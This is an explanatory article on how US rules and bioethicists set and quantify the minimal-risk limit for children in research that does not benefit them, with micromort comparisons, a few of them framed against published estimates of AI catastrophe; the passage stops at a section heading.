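# Minimal-risk limits for children in research compared with published estimates of AI catastrophe

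## The limit on risk that parents may accept for a child in research

US research rules ordinarily let a parent accept no more than minimal risk for a child who gains nothing from a study. Bioethicists who have tried to quantify minimal risk put it at roughly the risk of a car trip. Some AI researchers put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at several per cent, a risk that children would share with everyone else. The question is whether a guardian could accept a risk that large on a child's behalf, and how much the answer depends on the period, outcome and benefits included in the comparison.

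### Permission in place of consent

Adults give informed consent to join a medical study after researchers explain what they will do and what could go wrong. Children cannot legally give this consent, so the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asks for permission and assent instead in the research it conducts or funds. Permission is the agreement of a parent or guardian. A guardian here is someone whom state or local law authorises to consent to the child's general medical care. Assent is the child's own agreement, which researchers must normally seek from children mature enough to give it. Silence does not count as assent.

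State law determines who counts as a child in research. The age of adulthood is eighteen in most states, but HHS notes that sixteen-year-olds who may legally consent to a treatment can count as adults in a study of that treatment.

Parents can accept less research risk for a child than competent adults can accept for themselves. Federal rules allow a competent adult to join a study that carries more than minimal risk and offers them no benefit. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) attributes this to an assumption that adults can decide such things for themselves. Before a study can enrol any child, an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that vets research on people, must find that the study fits one of the categories the rules permit. If the board finds too much risk, the child cannot take part, even if the parent is willing.

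Parental permission is not enough without a limit because a parent who accepts a risk for the benefit of strangers is risking the child's safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes a general worry that studies that put people at risk for others' sake may use them as mere means to collect information for future patients. An adult's free agreement partly answers that worry, but a four-year-old has not agreed. Some critics conclude that nobody should expose children to research risks for the benefit of unrelated people, and *The Ethics of Net-Risk Pediatric Research* concedes that no reply to them has won widespread acceptance. The practice that supplies the limit is therefore in some philosophical dispute, and a person who sides with these critics would want a stricter limit than the one in the rules.

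However, a limit of zero would rule out research that children need. Before doctors can test whether a medicine works in children, they usually need to know how a child's body absorbs and clears it, since that determines the dose. The studies that measure this, called pharmacokinetic studies, typically offer the children in them no benefit that would make up for the risk, and even a single blood draw carries a very small risk of more than trivial harm. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, argues that a ban on all such research could severely damage society's ability to find out which medicines are safe and effective for children. The rules set a low limit above zero, and anyone who defends them has to accept that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a few children will eventually die if enough studies are done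 at the permitted level.

### Net risk and the ceiling

The limit does not apply to every risk in a study. The rules can allow a child with leukaemia to receive a highly toxic experimental drug because the drug may save that child. In such cases, HHS requires that the expected benefit to the child justify the risk, and that the balance of benefit and risk be at least as favourable as that of the available alternatives.

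The limit applies to net risk, the part of a risk that no expected benefit to the same person makes up for. In the simplest case, researchers take a blood sample purely for their own measurements, and all of its risk is net risk because the child gets nothing from it. A treatment that does the child some good can also carry net risk if something better was available. Suppose a new drug cuts a child's chance of dying from a disease by 50 in a million and adds a 30 in a million chance of fatal side effects. Its benefit outweighs its risk. But if the standard drug gives the same protection with side effects of only 10 in a million, a child who receives the new drug instead bears a net risk of 20 in a million. An experimental treatment whose benefits outweigh its own risks may also weaken another treatment that the child is taking, and that loss counts too.

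Wendler uses a malaria trial to show how a board should do the sorting. Every child in the trial gets the standard treatment, and half of them, chosen at random, also get an experimental drug. All the children give blood, mostly for their own care, but the researchers also take a few extra samples and some extra volume.

1. The board sets aside whatever the children would have received anyway, which here means the standard treatment and the clinical blood draws.
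2. It weighs what remains, item by item, against the alternatives, including doing nothing. The experimental drug passes if its prospects for these children are good enough. The research blood has no prospects for them, so all its risk is net.
3. It compares the net risk with the permitted level.

Under the item-by-item rule, a trial's overall benefit to the child does not justify adding a risky procedure to serve the researchers. They could have offered the treatment without the procedure, so it needs its own justification.

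The ceiling here means the highest net risk that a guardian may accept for a child for the benefit of others. Wendler contrasts clinical care, where net risk should be zero, with research, where it may be small. A number for the ceiling therefore has little bearing on risks that come with a real expected gain for the child.

### What the rules count as minimal

For healthy children, the limit is minimal risk. US federal regulations (45 CFR 46.102(j), 2020) define this as a probability and size of harm or discomfort "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests.

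That sentence contains two standards. The routine-examination standard is narrower and easier to apply, because a check-up includes only a few things: height and weight, blood pressure, hearing and vision, perhaps a vaccination or a blood sample. But almost nothing in a check-up is dangerous. Wendler reads the recommendations for healthy children as including only one invasive examination, a heel prick at birth, and concludes that the standard would rule out practically all research with any net risk. The Institute of Medicine takes a somewhat broader view of what a check-up includes but agrees that its range of risk is modest.

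The daily-life standard covers a much wider range of risks. Children ride in cars, climb trees, swim and play football, and a few of them die doing so. Most attempts to put a number on the limit start with these activities because accident statistics exist for them.

The definition does not specify whose daily life it means. If it means the particular child's, researchers could expose a child from a violent neighbourhood, or one who already undergoes painful procedures, to more danger than other children. The Institute of Medicine rejected that reading as unjust and tied both standards to the experience of average, healthy, normal children. A federal advisory committee later recommended much the same, and added that the children should be living in safe environments. These recommendations are not part of the definition itself. They matter for any comparison with other dangers because, without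 them, a more dangerous world would raise the risk limit for the children living in it.

US rules also allow a "minor increase" over minimal risk in a study that does not benefit the child, if the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition and its procedures are comparable to what such a child already experiences or can expect. Both parents must generally give permission. If a study fits no category but addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, a board can refer it to the Secretary of HHS, who may approve it after consulting experts and inviting public comment. HHS sets no explicit limit on risk for these studies, requiring only that they follow "sound ethical principles", so the government has more latitude than review boards and parents.

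Review boards also disagree about where the limit lies. The Institute of Medicine mentions a board that approved, as minimal risk, an overnight hospital stay for healthy six- to ten-year-olds with two intravenous lines and hours of infusions. The board's minutes compared this with what a child might encounter while "playing in traffic". The study later moved to a higher risk category. Boards can also err by being too strict. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011) describes a board that held up a diabetes trial for six months, partly over a glucose drink with less sugar than a medium orange drink from McDonald's.

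The conference behind that paper considered a sharper definition and decided against it, because participants thought a precise rule would invite rigid application and political interference. They wanted more uniform practice under the existing wording. Levine and colleagues also say that boards, roughly, look for either the probability or the size of the harm to be small, and preferably both. Death is never a small harm, so a risk of death can meet this test only if its probability is small.

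### Micromorts, and the period a risk covers

The decision theorist Ronald Howard proposed the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, as a unit for small risks of dying. It is about the chance of getting twenty heads in twenty coin tosses. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* gives seven micromorts for running a marathon. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, give ten for a general anaesthetic, excluding the risk of the operation itself.

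A survey cited by Levine and colleagues shows roughly where some review boards put the limit. Review board chairs were asked to classify a pharmacokinetic study in children with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which is 10 micromorts, the same as the anaesthetic. Seven per cent called it minimal risk, 30 per cent called it a minor increase, and the rest put it higher. The study was hypothetical, and the Institute of Medicine adds that it is unclear whether the chairs gave their own views or guessed at other people's. Still, 10 micromorts with no benefit to the child was more than most of them would readily approve.

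Micromorts count only deaths, but the legal definition also covers injury, pain and fear, so a procedure can be well under the ceiling in micromorts and still exceed it on other grounds. A figure in micromorts is also meaningless without a unit of exposure, such as a trip, a dive or a night in hospital, as Spiegelhalter and Pearson insist. The period or occasion that a probability covers is its window, and three kinds of window come up often.

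- **Per event.** The anaesthetic carries 10 micromorts each time. Someone who never has an operation never bears this risk, and someone who has five bears it five times.
- **Per year.** In 2008, 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales died of external causes, meaning accidents, murders, suicides and the like. That comes to about 333 micromorts per person per year, or a little under one a day.
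- **Over a lifetime.** Spiegelhalter and Pearson take a lifetime as about 30,000 days. At the 2008 rate, those days add up to about 27,000 micromorts, which is a 2.7 per cent chance of dying from an external cause at some point.

The yearly figure of 333 in a million and the lifetime figure of 2.7 per cent describe the same danger over different lengths of time. The yearly rate is an average over adults and children, not a rate for children, and the lifetime figure assumes that it stays constant. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p* of death, the chance of dying over *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *p* when that product is small. When the product is large, multiplication overstates the risk and can even give a probability above one.

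A car-trip figure gives the risk of a single trip, while a probability of human extinction by 2100 covers more than seventy years. Comparing them directly would repeat the mistake of concluding that a danger of 2.7 per cent is eighty times worse than one of 333 in a million.

The legal definition refers to the harms of daily life without specifying whether that means the harms of a day, a year or a childhood. The Institute of Medicine tells boards to consider how long a study lasts and how many procedures it includes, since several procedures that are each minimal-risk can exceed the limit together, but it does not say what period of ordinary life to compare the study with. With the English and Welsh figures, the limit is about 1 micromort if that period is a day and 333 if it is a year, and the wording of the regulation allows either.

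## How minimal risk was turned into numbers

### Rules without a number

The US definition of minimal risk gives review boards a standard of comparison but no numerical limit. Levine and colleagues explain that the drafters of the regulations deliberately left each board to decide how much risk was acceptable, in keeping with a commitment to local control. The special protections for children date from 1983. *Clearing Muddy Waters*, a paper by Duenas, Wilfond and Johnson on research into rare childhood diseases, reports that nobody had evaluated or substantively revised them in more than 35 years.

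Guidelines elsewhere were little more precise when Wendler compared them in 2006. The Kenyan and Indian guidelines required boards to make sure that the risks were low. The Council of Europe and the UK's Medical Research Council allowed at most "a very slight and temporary negative impact" on the child's health, and boards had to work out what counted as slight. Australia and South Africa used the daily-life comparison, which South Africa limited to daily life in a stable society. The oldest and clearest limit was in the German guidelines of 1931, which prohibited research that "in any way endangers the child". This amounts to a limit of zero.

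Two British bodies took up the subject in 1986. An Institute of Medical Ethics working group published its report, *Medical research with children*, edited by Nicholson (1986), and the Royal College of Physicians wrote about healthy volunteers. *Risk Assessment and Management for Medically Complex Potential Living Kidney Donors* (Petrini, 2011) describes how the college used "minimal risk" for two situations. One is a small chance of a trivial reaction, such as a headache. The other is a very remote chance of serious disability or death, which should be no greater than the risk to a passenger on a scheduled flight. A flight is a more definite standard than "slight", but a board would still have to choose a flight and find its accident rate, which would vary with the airline and the decade.

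Without a number, people who assess the same procedure often disagree. The Institute of Medicine describes a 1981 survey in which 14 per cent of paediatric researchers and department chairs rated puncturing an infant's eardrum as minimal risk or less, 46 per cent as a minor increase over minimal risk, and 40 per cent as more than that. About twenty years later, in the survey of review board chairs that also included the hypothetical pharmacokinetic study, 81 per cent called a single blood draw minimal risk and 17 per cent called it a minor increase. For one blood draw a week over six weeks, 15 per cent chose minimal risk and 32 per cent chose more than a minor increase. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, whom the Institute of Medicine quotes, objected that the daily-life comparison tries to explain something obscure by something more obscure, since few people know how much risk daily life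 contains.

### Car trips and basketball games

In *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard*, Wendler, Belsky, Thompson and colleagues (2005) looked for data on how often ordinary activities injure or kill children. They expressed the results as harms per million instances of an activity, such as a car trip or a game of basketball. A review board could then compare a single study procedure with a single trip or game.

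They estimated the risk of death from an average car trip at about 0.06 per million for children aged 14 and under, or one death in roughly 17 million trips, and about 0.4 per million for ages 15 to 19. For trips that are more dangerous than average but still ordinary, their estimates were ten times as high, at about 0.6 per million for the younger group and 4 per million for the older one.

Basketball seldom kills, but it causes many injuries. Per million instances of play, the authors counted about 1,900 injuries (one in about 530), including 180 broken bones and 58 permanent disabilities (one in about 17,000).

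These figures depend on how well both the activity and the harm have been counted. Officials record nearly every road death, but nobody records every car trip a child takes. *The Relative Risks of School Travel* (2002), a National Academies report comparing ways of getting to school, found only one dataset with usable national figures on how much people travel, a government household survey. A risk per trip therefore includes any errors people make when reporting their travel, so the second decimal place of a figure such as 0.06 is uncertain.

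The federal advisory committee that asked for safe environments, and whose recommendations HHS publishes, also wanted boards to compare a study's risks with those faced by children of the same age and stage of development, and to judge safety by US conditions even for studies abroad. On this reading, a board reviewing a study of ten-year-olds should use the figures for children aged 14 and under. A risk of death equal to that of an average car trip at sixteen would then be nearly seven times too high at ten.

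Wendler, Belsky and colleagues thought that review boards are often too cautious, because boards restrict procedures no riskier than ordinary life. They also worried that the standard sometimes protects children too little. The basketball figures show why both can be true. If researchers gave 17,000 healthy children a procedure as risky as one game, they could expect to injure about 32 of them, break bones in three and leave one permanently disabled. A board that applied the daily-life comparison literally could call this minimal risk, even though the children gained nothing from it.

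Some boards share this worry. In its guide for researchers, *Risk and Benefit*, the review board of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) accepts that the risks of daily life, such as the risk of dying in a car, may seem too great for healthy child volunteers.

Press coverage of the study also shows how easily units can be misreported. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* says a child's risk of going to hospital with an injury is as high as one in 250, but does not say over what period. It also gives a daily risk of accidental death of one in 100,000 for ages 15 to 19, which is almost certainly a mistake. At that rate, accidents would kill about 3,650 in every million teenagers each year, about eleven times the rate at which external causes killed people of all ages in England and Wales in 2008. A board that used the daily figure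 as a limit would allow 25 times the risk of an average teenage car trip.

### A method for comparing harms

The 2005 figures gave boards a list of ordinary risks but no procedure for comparing a study with them. A blood draw can cause bruising or fainting, and a car trip can cause a broken leg or death, so a board needs some way to decide which harms to compare. In *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010) proposed a method they called the systematic evaluation of research risks.

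Rid and colleagues mainly objected that boards rely on intuition. People tend to rate familiar things as safer than unfamiliar ones, even when the familiar ones are more dangerous. Boards also repeat each other's work, with thousands of them assessing the same common procedures. Some US boards have had as little as eight minutes for a new study. Rid and colleagues wanted a few national or regional committees to set default ratings, so that local boards would only need to check whether something about their own setting changed the rating. The committees would follow four steps.

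1. List the harms that the procedure could cause.
2. Place each harm on a scale of seven levels, according to how bad it is.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is, from data where possible.
4. Compare each likelihood with the likelihood of an equally bad harm from an accepted activity, such as a car trip.

If none of the procedure's harms is meaningfully more likely than the comparable harm from the accepted activity, the procedure's risk does not exceed the activity's. The test includes "meaningfully" because two likelihoods will rarely match exactly. Rid and colleagues leave it to the committee to judge whether a 25 in 100,000 chance of a broken bone should count as equivalent to a 20 in 100,000 chance.

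The four-step method keeps the likelihood of a harm separate from its severity. A board compares headaches with headaches and deaths with deaths, so an unusually low chance of headaches cannot make up for a high chance of death. CHOP's guide instead defines a procedure's risk as the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its magnitude. Under that definition, a procedure that causes many headaches could carry the same total risk as one that very occasionally kills.

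The seven levels are negligible (a bruise), small (a cold), moderate (a simple broken bone), significant (a torn knee ligament that leaves the joint unstable), major (the loss of a finger), severe (paraplegia) and catastrophic (death or severe dementia). Rid and colleagues started with five levels and added two after focus groups, academic meetings and consultation with 43 international experts. They weighed seven features of a harm, including how it feels, how long it lasts, how much it interferes with the person's life goals, and whether the person can adapt to it.

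The scale's examples assume a healthy adult, and Rid and colleagues acknowledge that a harm could belong at a different level for a child. The scale measures harm to one participant. Its top level is that person's death, and it has no level for events that kill many people.

### Allergy tests and liver biopsies

To try out the method, Rid and colleagues chose driving and sports as the accepted activities for comparison, because good data exist and because people accept these risks even when they gain nothing themselves. For example, someone might drive to a charity event or join a charity basketball game without enjoying basketball. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* argues that the same threshold is a reasonable trade-off between safety and the pursuit of a meaningful life.

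They then applied the four steps to an allergy skin test and a liver biopsy. In the skin test, a clinician pricks the skin with small amounts of substances that might cause a reaction. In the biopsy, a clinician removes a small piece of liver with a needle through the skin. Three physicians, a nurse and a philosopher sorted the possible harms into levels. The table gives the main results as estimated harms per 100,000, and its second column lists the accepted activity for each level.

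| Level of harm | Accepted activity | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise: about 100,000 | Brief pain: about 100,000 | Brief mild pain: about 100,000 |
| Small | Common cold, in one day: about 22,000 | Mild allergic reaction: 11 to 30 | Anxiety beforehand: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Broken or dislocated bone, in a surfing contest: about 70 | Moderate or severe reaction: 2 to 5 | Bleeding that needs a transfusion: 160 to 733 |
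| Significant | Torn knee ligament, in a sports practice: about 8 | Included in the 2 to 5 above | Bleeding that needs surgery or a similar procedure: 67 |
| Major | Loss of a finger, in a service-sector workday: about 0.008 | None listed | None listed |
| Severe | Paraplegia, in a day of skiing: about 0.03 | None listed | None listed |
| Catastrophic | Death, in a riskier car trip: about 0.2 | About 0, with one reported case | 0 to 40 |

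The allergy test has six possible harms, and none is more likely than a harm of the same severity from the accepted activities. Rid and colleagues therefore conclude that the test is minimal risk on this reading of the rules. In the survey of board chairs, only 23 per cent put it in that category, while 43 per cent called it a minor increase over minimal risk and 27 per cent rated it higher. If the estimates are right, most of the chairs were too cautious, which is one of the two faults the 2005 paper described.

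The liver biopsy has eighteen possible harms and fails the comparison. Its risk of death may be as high as 40 in 100,000, or 400 micromorts, which is 200 times the risk of the riskier car trip. However, the range starts at zero, so a board that used only the lowest estimate would find no excess deaths. The evidence that the biopsy exceeds minimal risk is stronger for harms less severe than death. Even the lowest estimate for bleeding that needs a transfusion is more than twice the risk of a broken bone in a surfing contest. Bleeding that needs surgery or a similar procedure is about eight times as likely as a torn ligament in sports practice.

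Rid and colleagues also list perforation of the colon among the harms that are more likely than their counterparts in daily life, but by their own figures it is less likely, at 4 in 100,000 compared with 8 in 100,000 for the torn ligament. This error does not change the result, because other harms at the same level are more likely than the torn ligament. However, comparing harms one at a time can miss their combined risk. The biopsy has five possible harms at the "significant" level, and together they come to between 98 and 152 per 100,000 if no patient suffers two of them.

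The accepted activities in the table come from different groups of people, including children, adolescents and working adults, and their units range from a single trip to a whole day. No single activity has all seven risks. As a result, a less serious harm can have a stricter limit than a more serious one. Taken literally, the figures would rule out a procedure with a one in 5 million chance of causing the loss of a finger, but allow a procedure with a one in a million chance of causing death. Rid and colleagues chose these activities only to illustrate the method, and say that others must decide which activities are appropriate. A committee that wanted to use the table for children would have to replace most of the second column.

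### Weak evidence and negligible risks

Rid and colleagues grade the evidence behind each likelihood. Fewer than 100 observations count as weak evidence, 100 to 1,000 as moderate and more than 1,000 as strong. The grade falls if the study had poor methods, if its patients or setting differed too much from those of the planned research, or if medical practice has since changed. Expert opinion always counts as weak. The grade doesn't change the estimate, but a committee can use it to be more cautious when the evidence is weak. Rid and colleagues give no rule for how much caution a weak grade requires.

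Even strong evidence on this scale may be of little use for estimating the risk of rare deaths. If 1,000 people undergo a procedure and none dies, a common statistical rule puts the risk of death below about 3 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is 3,000 micromorts, about 1,500 times the risk of the riskier car trip. Confirming that a procedure kills no more often than a car trip would take observations of millions of people, and few research procedures have records of that many. For most procedures, a board's estimate of the risk of death therefore depends partly on counting deaths and partly on judgement about how the procedure could kill someone.

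The method ignores likelihoods below 0.001 per 100,000, or one in 100 million, the lowest value on its graphs. This cutoff is a convention, based on the assumption that anything less likely would not change a moral judgement. It equals 0.01 micromorts, a sixth of the risk of an average car trip for a child of 14 or under. The cutoff marks the level at which a risk becomes too small to consider, not the most risk that a guardian may accept.

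### The figures in use

The guide from CHOP's review board gives the figure of 0.06 deaths per million car trips for children and lists the 2005 and 2010 papers as references. It also gives a daily risk of death of about 1.5 per million children. The daily figure is 25 times the per-trip figure and is not broken down by cause. If it includes deaths from disease, it is a poor guide to the risks that parents choose to accept.

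The guide adds a test based on what parents allow. Most parents let their children play basketball or soccer, but many do not let them play American football or drive alone late at night. CHOP suggests that the activities many parents forbid could carry at least a minor increase over minimal risk. If the figure of 4 deaths per million riskier trips at ages 15 to 19 reflects the late-night driving that many parents forbid, it is too high to set the limit on minimal risk.

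CHOP's ratings of particular procedures broadly agree with the published comparisons. The board puts research-only liver biopsies above minimal risk because they can cause bleeding. It treats sedation and contrast agents, which make some tissues easier to see on a scan, as a minor increase over minimal risk. *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* compares MRI with the everyday experience of healthy children and similarly concludes that the scan itself stays within minimal risk but sedation and contrast exceed it.

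CHOP also treats general anaesthesia as a minor increase over minimal risk for healthy children if a qualified practitioner gives it. Spiegelhalter and Pearson put the risk of an anaesthetic at 10 micromorts, but their figure was not specific to healthy children. If it holds for them, CHOP allows a risk of death that most of the surveyed chairs placed above a minor increase when they rated the pharmacokinetic study. The chairs may have reacted to the stated number, while CHOP's board was rating a procedure that doctors use every day.

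CHOP does set numerical limits for radiation. Its board generally treats a dose of up to 1 millisievert a year as minimal risk. The upper limit for a minor increase over minimal risk is between 5 and 50 millisieverts a year, depending on the child and the reason for the exposure. These limits cover a year, unlike the car-trip figures. For many other procedures, including common ones, the exact risk is unknown, and CHOP says its board then has to use its best judgement and precedent.

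### Older road data and newer opinion surveys

The car-trip figures are more than twenty years old, and the danger of a trip depends on cars, roads and drivers. But even a large change in road safety would affect the limit less than the choice of trip. If the risk per trip had halved or doubled since 2005, the average for children aged 14 and under would be 0.03 or 0.12 deaths per million, respectively. Using riskier trips instead of average ones would raise a board's limit tenfold.

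If the limit follows road statistics, safer cars would lower the risk that researchers may impose on children and worse driving would raise it, even if the research stayed the same. The recommendation to use children in safe environments reduces this problem but does not remove it, because ordinary roads count as part of a safe environment. A board could avoid the problem by fixing the number permanently, but it would then have to justify the number by something other than a comparison with current daily life.

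In January 2022 the American Academy of Pediatrics' journal published a survey that asked 1,658 US adults how much risk is acceptable in research with children. Eighty-five per cent supported research that poses minimal risk, and 60.9 per cent said somewhat higher risks can be acceptable if the study offers greater benefits. According to Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies*, about half supported studies with more serious risks, including a 1 per cent chance of death for children with a short life expectancy, if the research could lead to life-extending treatments for future patients.

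One per cent is 10,000 micromorts, far above any figure that bioethicists have taken from daily life. But this result is weak support for a general ceiling at that level. The question concerned children who were likely to die soon anyway, and only a quarter of respondents said they would enrol their own child in such a study, which is closer to the decision a guardian makes. The survey does show that people's views depend heavily on what society gains from the study. By contrast, the US limit for a healthy child does not change with the value of the research, unless a board refers the study to the Secretary of HHS.

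### Candidate ceilings

The table lists the figures that could serve as a ceiling on a child's risk of death, from lowest to highest. The anaesthetic figure reflects a minor increase over minimal risk, which US rules allow only for children with a relevant disorder or condition. The survey figure applies only to children who are expected to die young. The college's comparison with a flight comes last because it has no number. Basketball is missing because its figures are for injuries. The corresponding ceiling for disability would be 58 cases per million games.

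| Comparison | Micromorts | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average car trip, ages 14 and under | 0.06 | One trip | Wendler, Belsky and colleagues |
| Average car trip, ages 15 to 19 | 0.4 | One trip | Wendler, Belsky and colleagues |
| Riskier ordinary car trip, ages 14 and under | 0.6 | One trip | Wendler, Belsky and colleagues |
| Child's overall risk of death | 1.5 | One day | CHOP |
| Riskier car trip, adolescents and adults | 2 | One trip | Rid and colleagues |
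| Riskier ordinary car trip, ages 15 to 19 | 4 | One trip | Wendler, Belsky and colleagues |
| General anaesthetic, as a minor increase over minimal risk | About 10 | One anaesthetic | Rating from CHOP, figure from Spiegelhalter and Pearson |
| Study of children with a short life expectancy, which about half of survey respondents supported | 10,000 | One study | Relias Media |
| Passenger on a scheduled flight | No figure | One flight | Royal College of Physicians, in Petrini |

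## Whether daily-life risk is a limit guardians must respect

The car-trip figures measure how much danger children ordinarily face, but they do not show that a guardian should accept the same danger for a child who gains nothing from it. Many children face persistent bullying, yet that would not justify a study that caused as much distress. A defence of the daily-life limit needs a reason to think ordinary risks are acceptable, as well as evidence that they are common.

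The bioethicist Ariella Binik defends daily-life risk as the limit in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (2017). She compares four readings of minimal risk: the risks of routine examinations, charitable activities, family life, and daily life in general. She asks whether each reading could cover children of all ages, fits common intuitions about how adults should treat children, and has a good reason for setting the limit at that level. In her view, only daily life passes all three tests.

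### Check-ups, charity work and family life

Binik objects to a limit based on routine examinations because doctors carry out check-ups to help the child. Parents accept the small risk of a vaccination because it protects their child, and that gives them no reason to accept the same risk when the child does not benefit. Binik's objection is to the reason for the limit, so someone who wants strict protection could still set the limit at check-up risks because they are so low, but would have to defend that low level on other grounds. Wendler adds the practical problem that some countries do not give children routine examinations, so a board there would have nothing to compare a study with.

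Wendler prefers to compare the risks of research with those of activities that help other people. As Binik describes his view, net risk in research should not exceed the risk of charitable activities that society considers acceptable for children, such as planting crops, visiting the sick or digging wells. A child who helps to dig a well and a child who gives blood for a study both take a small risk for strangers, and nobody can be sure in either case that the strangers will benefit. Some children in research also say they want to help. In *Children as controls in research; The voice of the volunteer*, a survey of 50 children from the comparison group of a Norwegian study, 82 per cent agreed that they took part to help researchers. But the survey covered only children who had taken part, so it doesn't show the motives of those who refused.

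Binik finds the comparison with charity too narrow. Adults also encourage children to take small risks to promote public health, democracy or religious harmony, and few people would call that charity. Her more serious objection is that infants do no charity work. Habitat for Humanity, which organises volunteers to build homes, bars children under 16 from its construction sites and accepts nobody under five. If charity set the limit, researchers could not justify any net risk to an infant, and doctors would know less about how to treat infants.

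Limiting the comparison to charitable activities probably makes little difference to the risk of death allowed. For a child who helps at a charity car wash, the greatest risk of dying may well be on the drive there, so a charity limit could be close to the car-trip figures.

Terrence Ackerman proposed in 1980 that researchers should expose a child to no more risk than parents may properly impose for educational purposes in family life. Parents make children wash dishes, at some risk of cuts, and take them on shopping trips that do not interest them. They may also put another family member first, for instance by keeping a healthy child waiting for hours in an emergency room while a doctor treats a sibling's broken bone.

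Binik objects to this reading because nobody can say exactly what parents may properly do. A limit set at whatever the law tolerates would be too high, because the state steps in only for abuse or neglect. What good parents should do is not a clear limit either, because good parents disagree. James Mill taught his son John Stuart Mill Greek at three and Latin at eight. The son became one of the most influential philosophers writing in English, but he blamed his father's training for the depression he suffered by the age of twenty. The family-life reading also leaves out infants, since parents do not generally give them a moral education.

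Family law lets a parent take a child skiing without asking a review board. The minimal-risk limit binds researchers and boards, because they ask parents to put a child at risk for other people's benefit. It is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a parent may accept for the sake of the child or the family, and a better guide to how much strangers may ask a parent to accept.

### Whether research replaces other risks

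*In Loco Parentis* (Freedman, Fuks and Weijer, 1993) defends the daily-life limit by treating research as a substitute for other activities. A child cannot play on a climbing frame while a nurse is taking blood, so if the blood draw is no more dangerous than playing, the child is no worse off for having spent the time in the clinic.

CHOP puts children's daily risk of death at about 1.5 per million (1.5 micromorts), which shows roughly how much risk a study could replace. A two-hour visit takes a twelfth of a day, so it replaces about 0.125 micromorts, or the risk of two average car trips for a child of 14 or under. A drug that carried 10 micromorts would have to take the child out of ordinary life for nearly a week to balance the risks. These estimates probably overstate the risk replaced, because the daily figure may include deaths from disease, which a clinic visit does not prevent, and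 the child usually has to travel to the clinic.

Binik replies that a study's risks can outlast the study. A child who has taken an experimental drug may go cycling while the drug is still acting, and so bear both risks at once. Freedman and colleagues would probably accept this, since they claimed only that research risks are "to a degree substitutive". Binik concludes that replacing daily-life risks can justify a research risk that ends with the procedure, but that any risk that lasts longer needs another defence.

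Her reply applies even more strongly to a danger that is always present. A child who faces some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe still rides in cars and swims, so that chance adds in full to the child's other risks.

### Misjudged risks or a reasonable trade

Wendler doubts that the size of daily risks justifies equal risks in research, because people accept daily risks without judging them accurately. Psychologists have found that people overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones, and judge an event to be likely if they can easily remember an example. People also expect bad things to happen to others rather than to themselves. Even people with extensive training in statistics make such mistakes. Binik quotes Wendler's 2010 book *The Ethics of Pediatric Research*, which concludes that people's attitude to everyday risks makes sense psychologically but "does not provide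 an ethical justification" for exposing children to the same level of risk. On this view, if a parent has never thought about the chance of a fatal crash, the parent's acceptance of that chance does not justify a researcher in imposing an equal one.

In his 2006 paper, Wendler used the same psychology to argue that boards should not rely on their own impressions of risk, and he described the daily-life comparison as an objective alternative. The two positions are compatible, because a shared comparison can make boards more consistent even if nobody has a moral reason for the level of risk it sets.

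Binik accepts the psychology but draws a different conclusion. Parents deciding whether to take a child to the grocery store think about whether they need groceries and have time, and do not look up accident rates. She expects most would still go if they learned they had underestimated the danger. She does not consider this irrational. People choose activities for their value and accept the risks that come with them, so daily risks are a reasonable trade between safety and the ability to live a meaningful life.

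Her prediction about these parents is plausible, but she cites no study that tested it, and people sometimes respond to evidence of danger, as when parents put small children in car seats. Binik allows for this by counting daily activities only when people do them in the accepted way, such as driving with a seat belt. If the published car-trip averages include children who died without a seat belt, her limit would be somewhat lower than those averages.

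A harder problem for Binik is that most daily activities benefit the child. Children climb in playgrounds because they enjoy it and it keeps them healthy, so a parent's acceptance of that risk is little evidence that risks without benefit are acceptable. Binik raises the same objection against check-ups. She replies that some ordinary activities do little for the child, such as riding along while a parent runs a work errand. Communities also value some activities for everyone's sake, such as recycling, in which a child risks a cut to benefit future people.

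The work errand is the more useful example because a car trip carries a measured risk of death and the child gets little or nothing from it, while recycling mainly involves a risk of cuts. Binik's examples therefore support a limit of about one ordinary car trip. They give much weaker support to a limit based on skiing or basketball, which children usually do for fun.

Binik also thinks that a number alone cannot settle the question, and she considers any purely quantitative limit partly arbitrary. Learning that recycling carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a cut, for example, would not tell a parent whether a child should recycle. On her account, a risk smaller than that of a car trip could still be wrong to impose if it served nothing the community had good reason to value.

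### Whose daily life counts

The case of children in a war zone is the clearest reason not to measure daily-life risk by the lives of the particular children in a study. Their risk of death or severe injury is so high that, as Binik points out, this standard could justify similarly dangerous research on them.

Binik, in *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, suggests comparing research risks with the risks faced by children who are not unduly burdened by their daily lives. She means children who fare well, with a high degree of health, play, meaningful relationships, bodily integrity and several other goods. Health alone would not be enough, because a healthy child can live in a war zone. The risks in a good life are more likely to be acceptable, which gives a reason to trust the comparison.

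The choice of which children's daily risks set the limit matters even more when a danger threatens all children. The Institute of Medicine uses the daily life of an average, healthy, normal child, which works if only a few children live in danger. If AI gave every child a serious chance of an early death, that chance would be part of the average child's daily life, and a literal reading of the standard would raise the limit on research risk too.

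Binik's list of goods would not clearly prevent this, since a child under such a threat could still have friends, good health and time to play. However, she also excludes high risks from circumstances outside a child's control, such as dangerous living conditions, and that would exclude a shared danger too. Anyone who uses daily life to judge the risk from AI therefore has to measure daily life without that risk.

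### How review boards apply the limit

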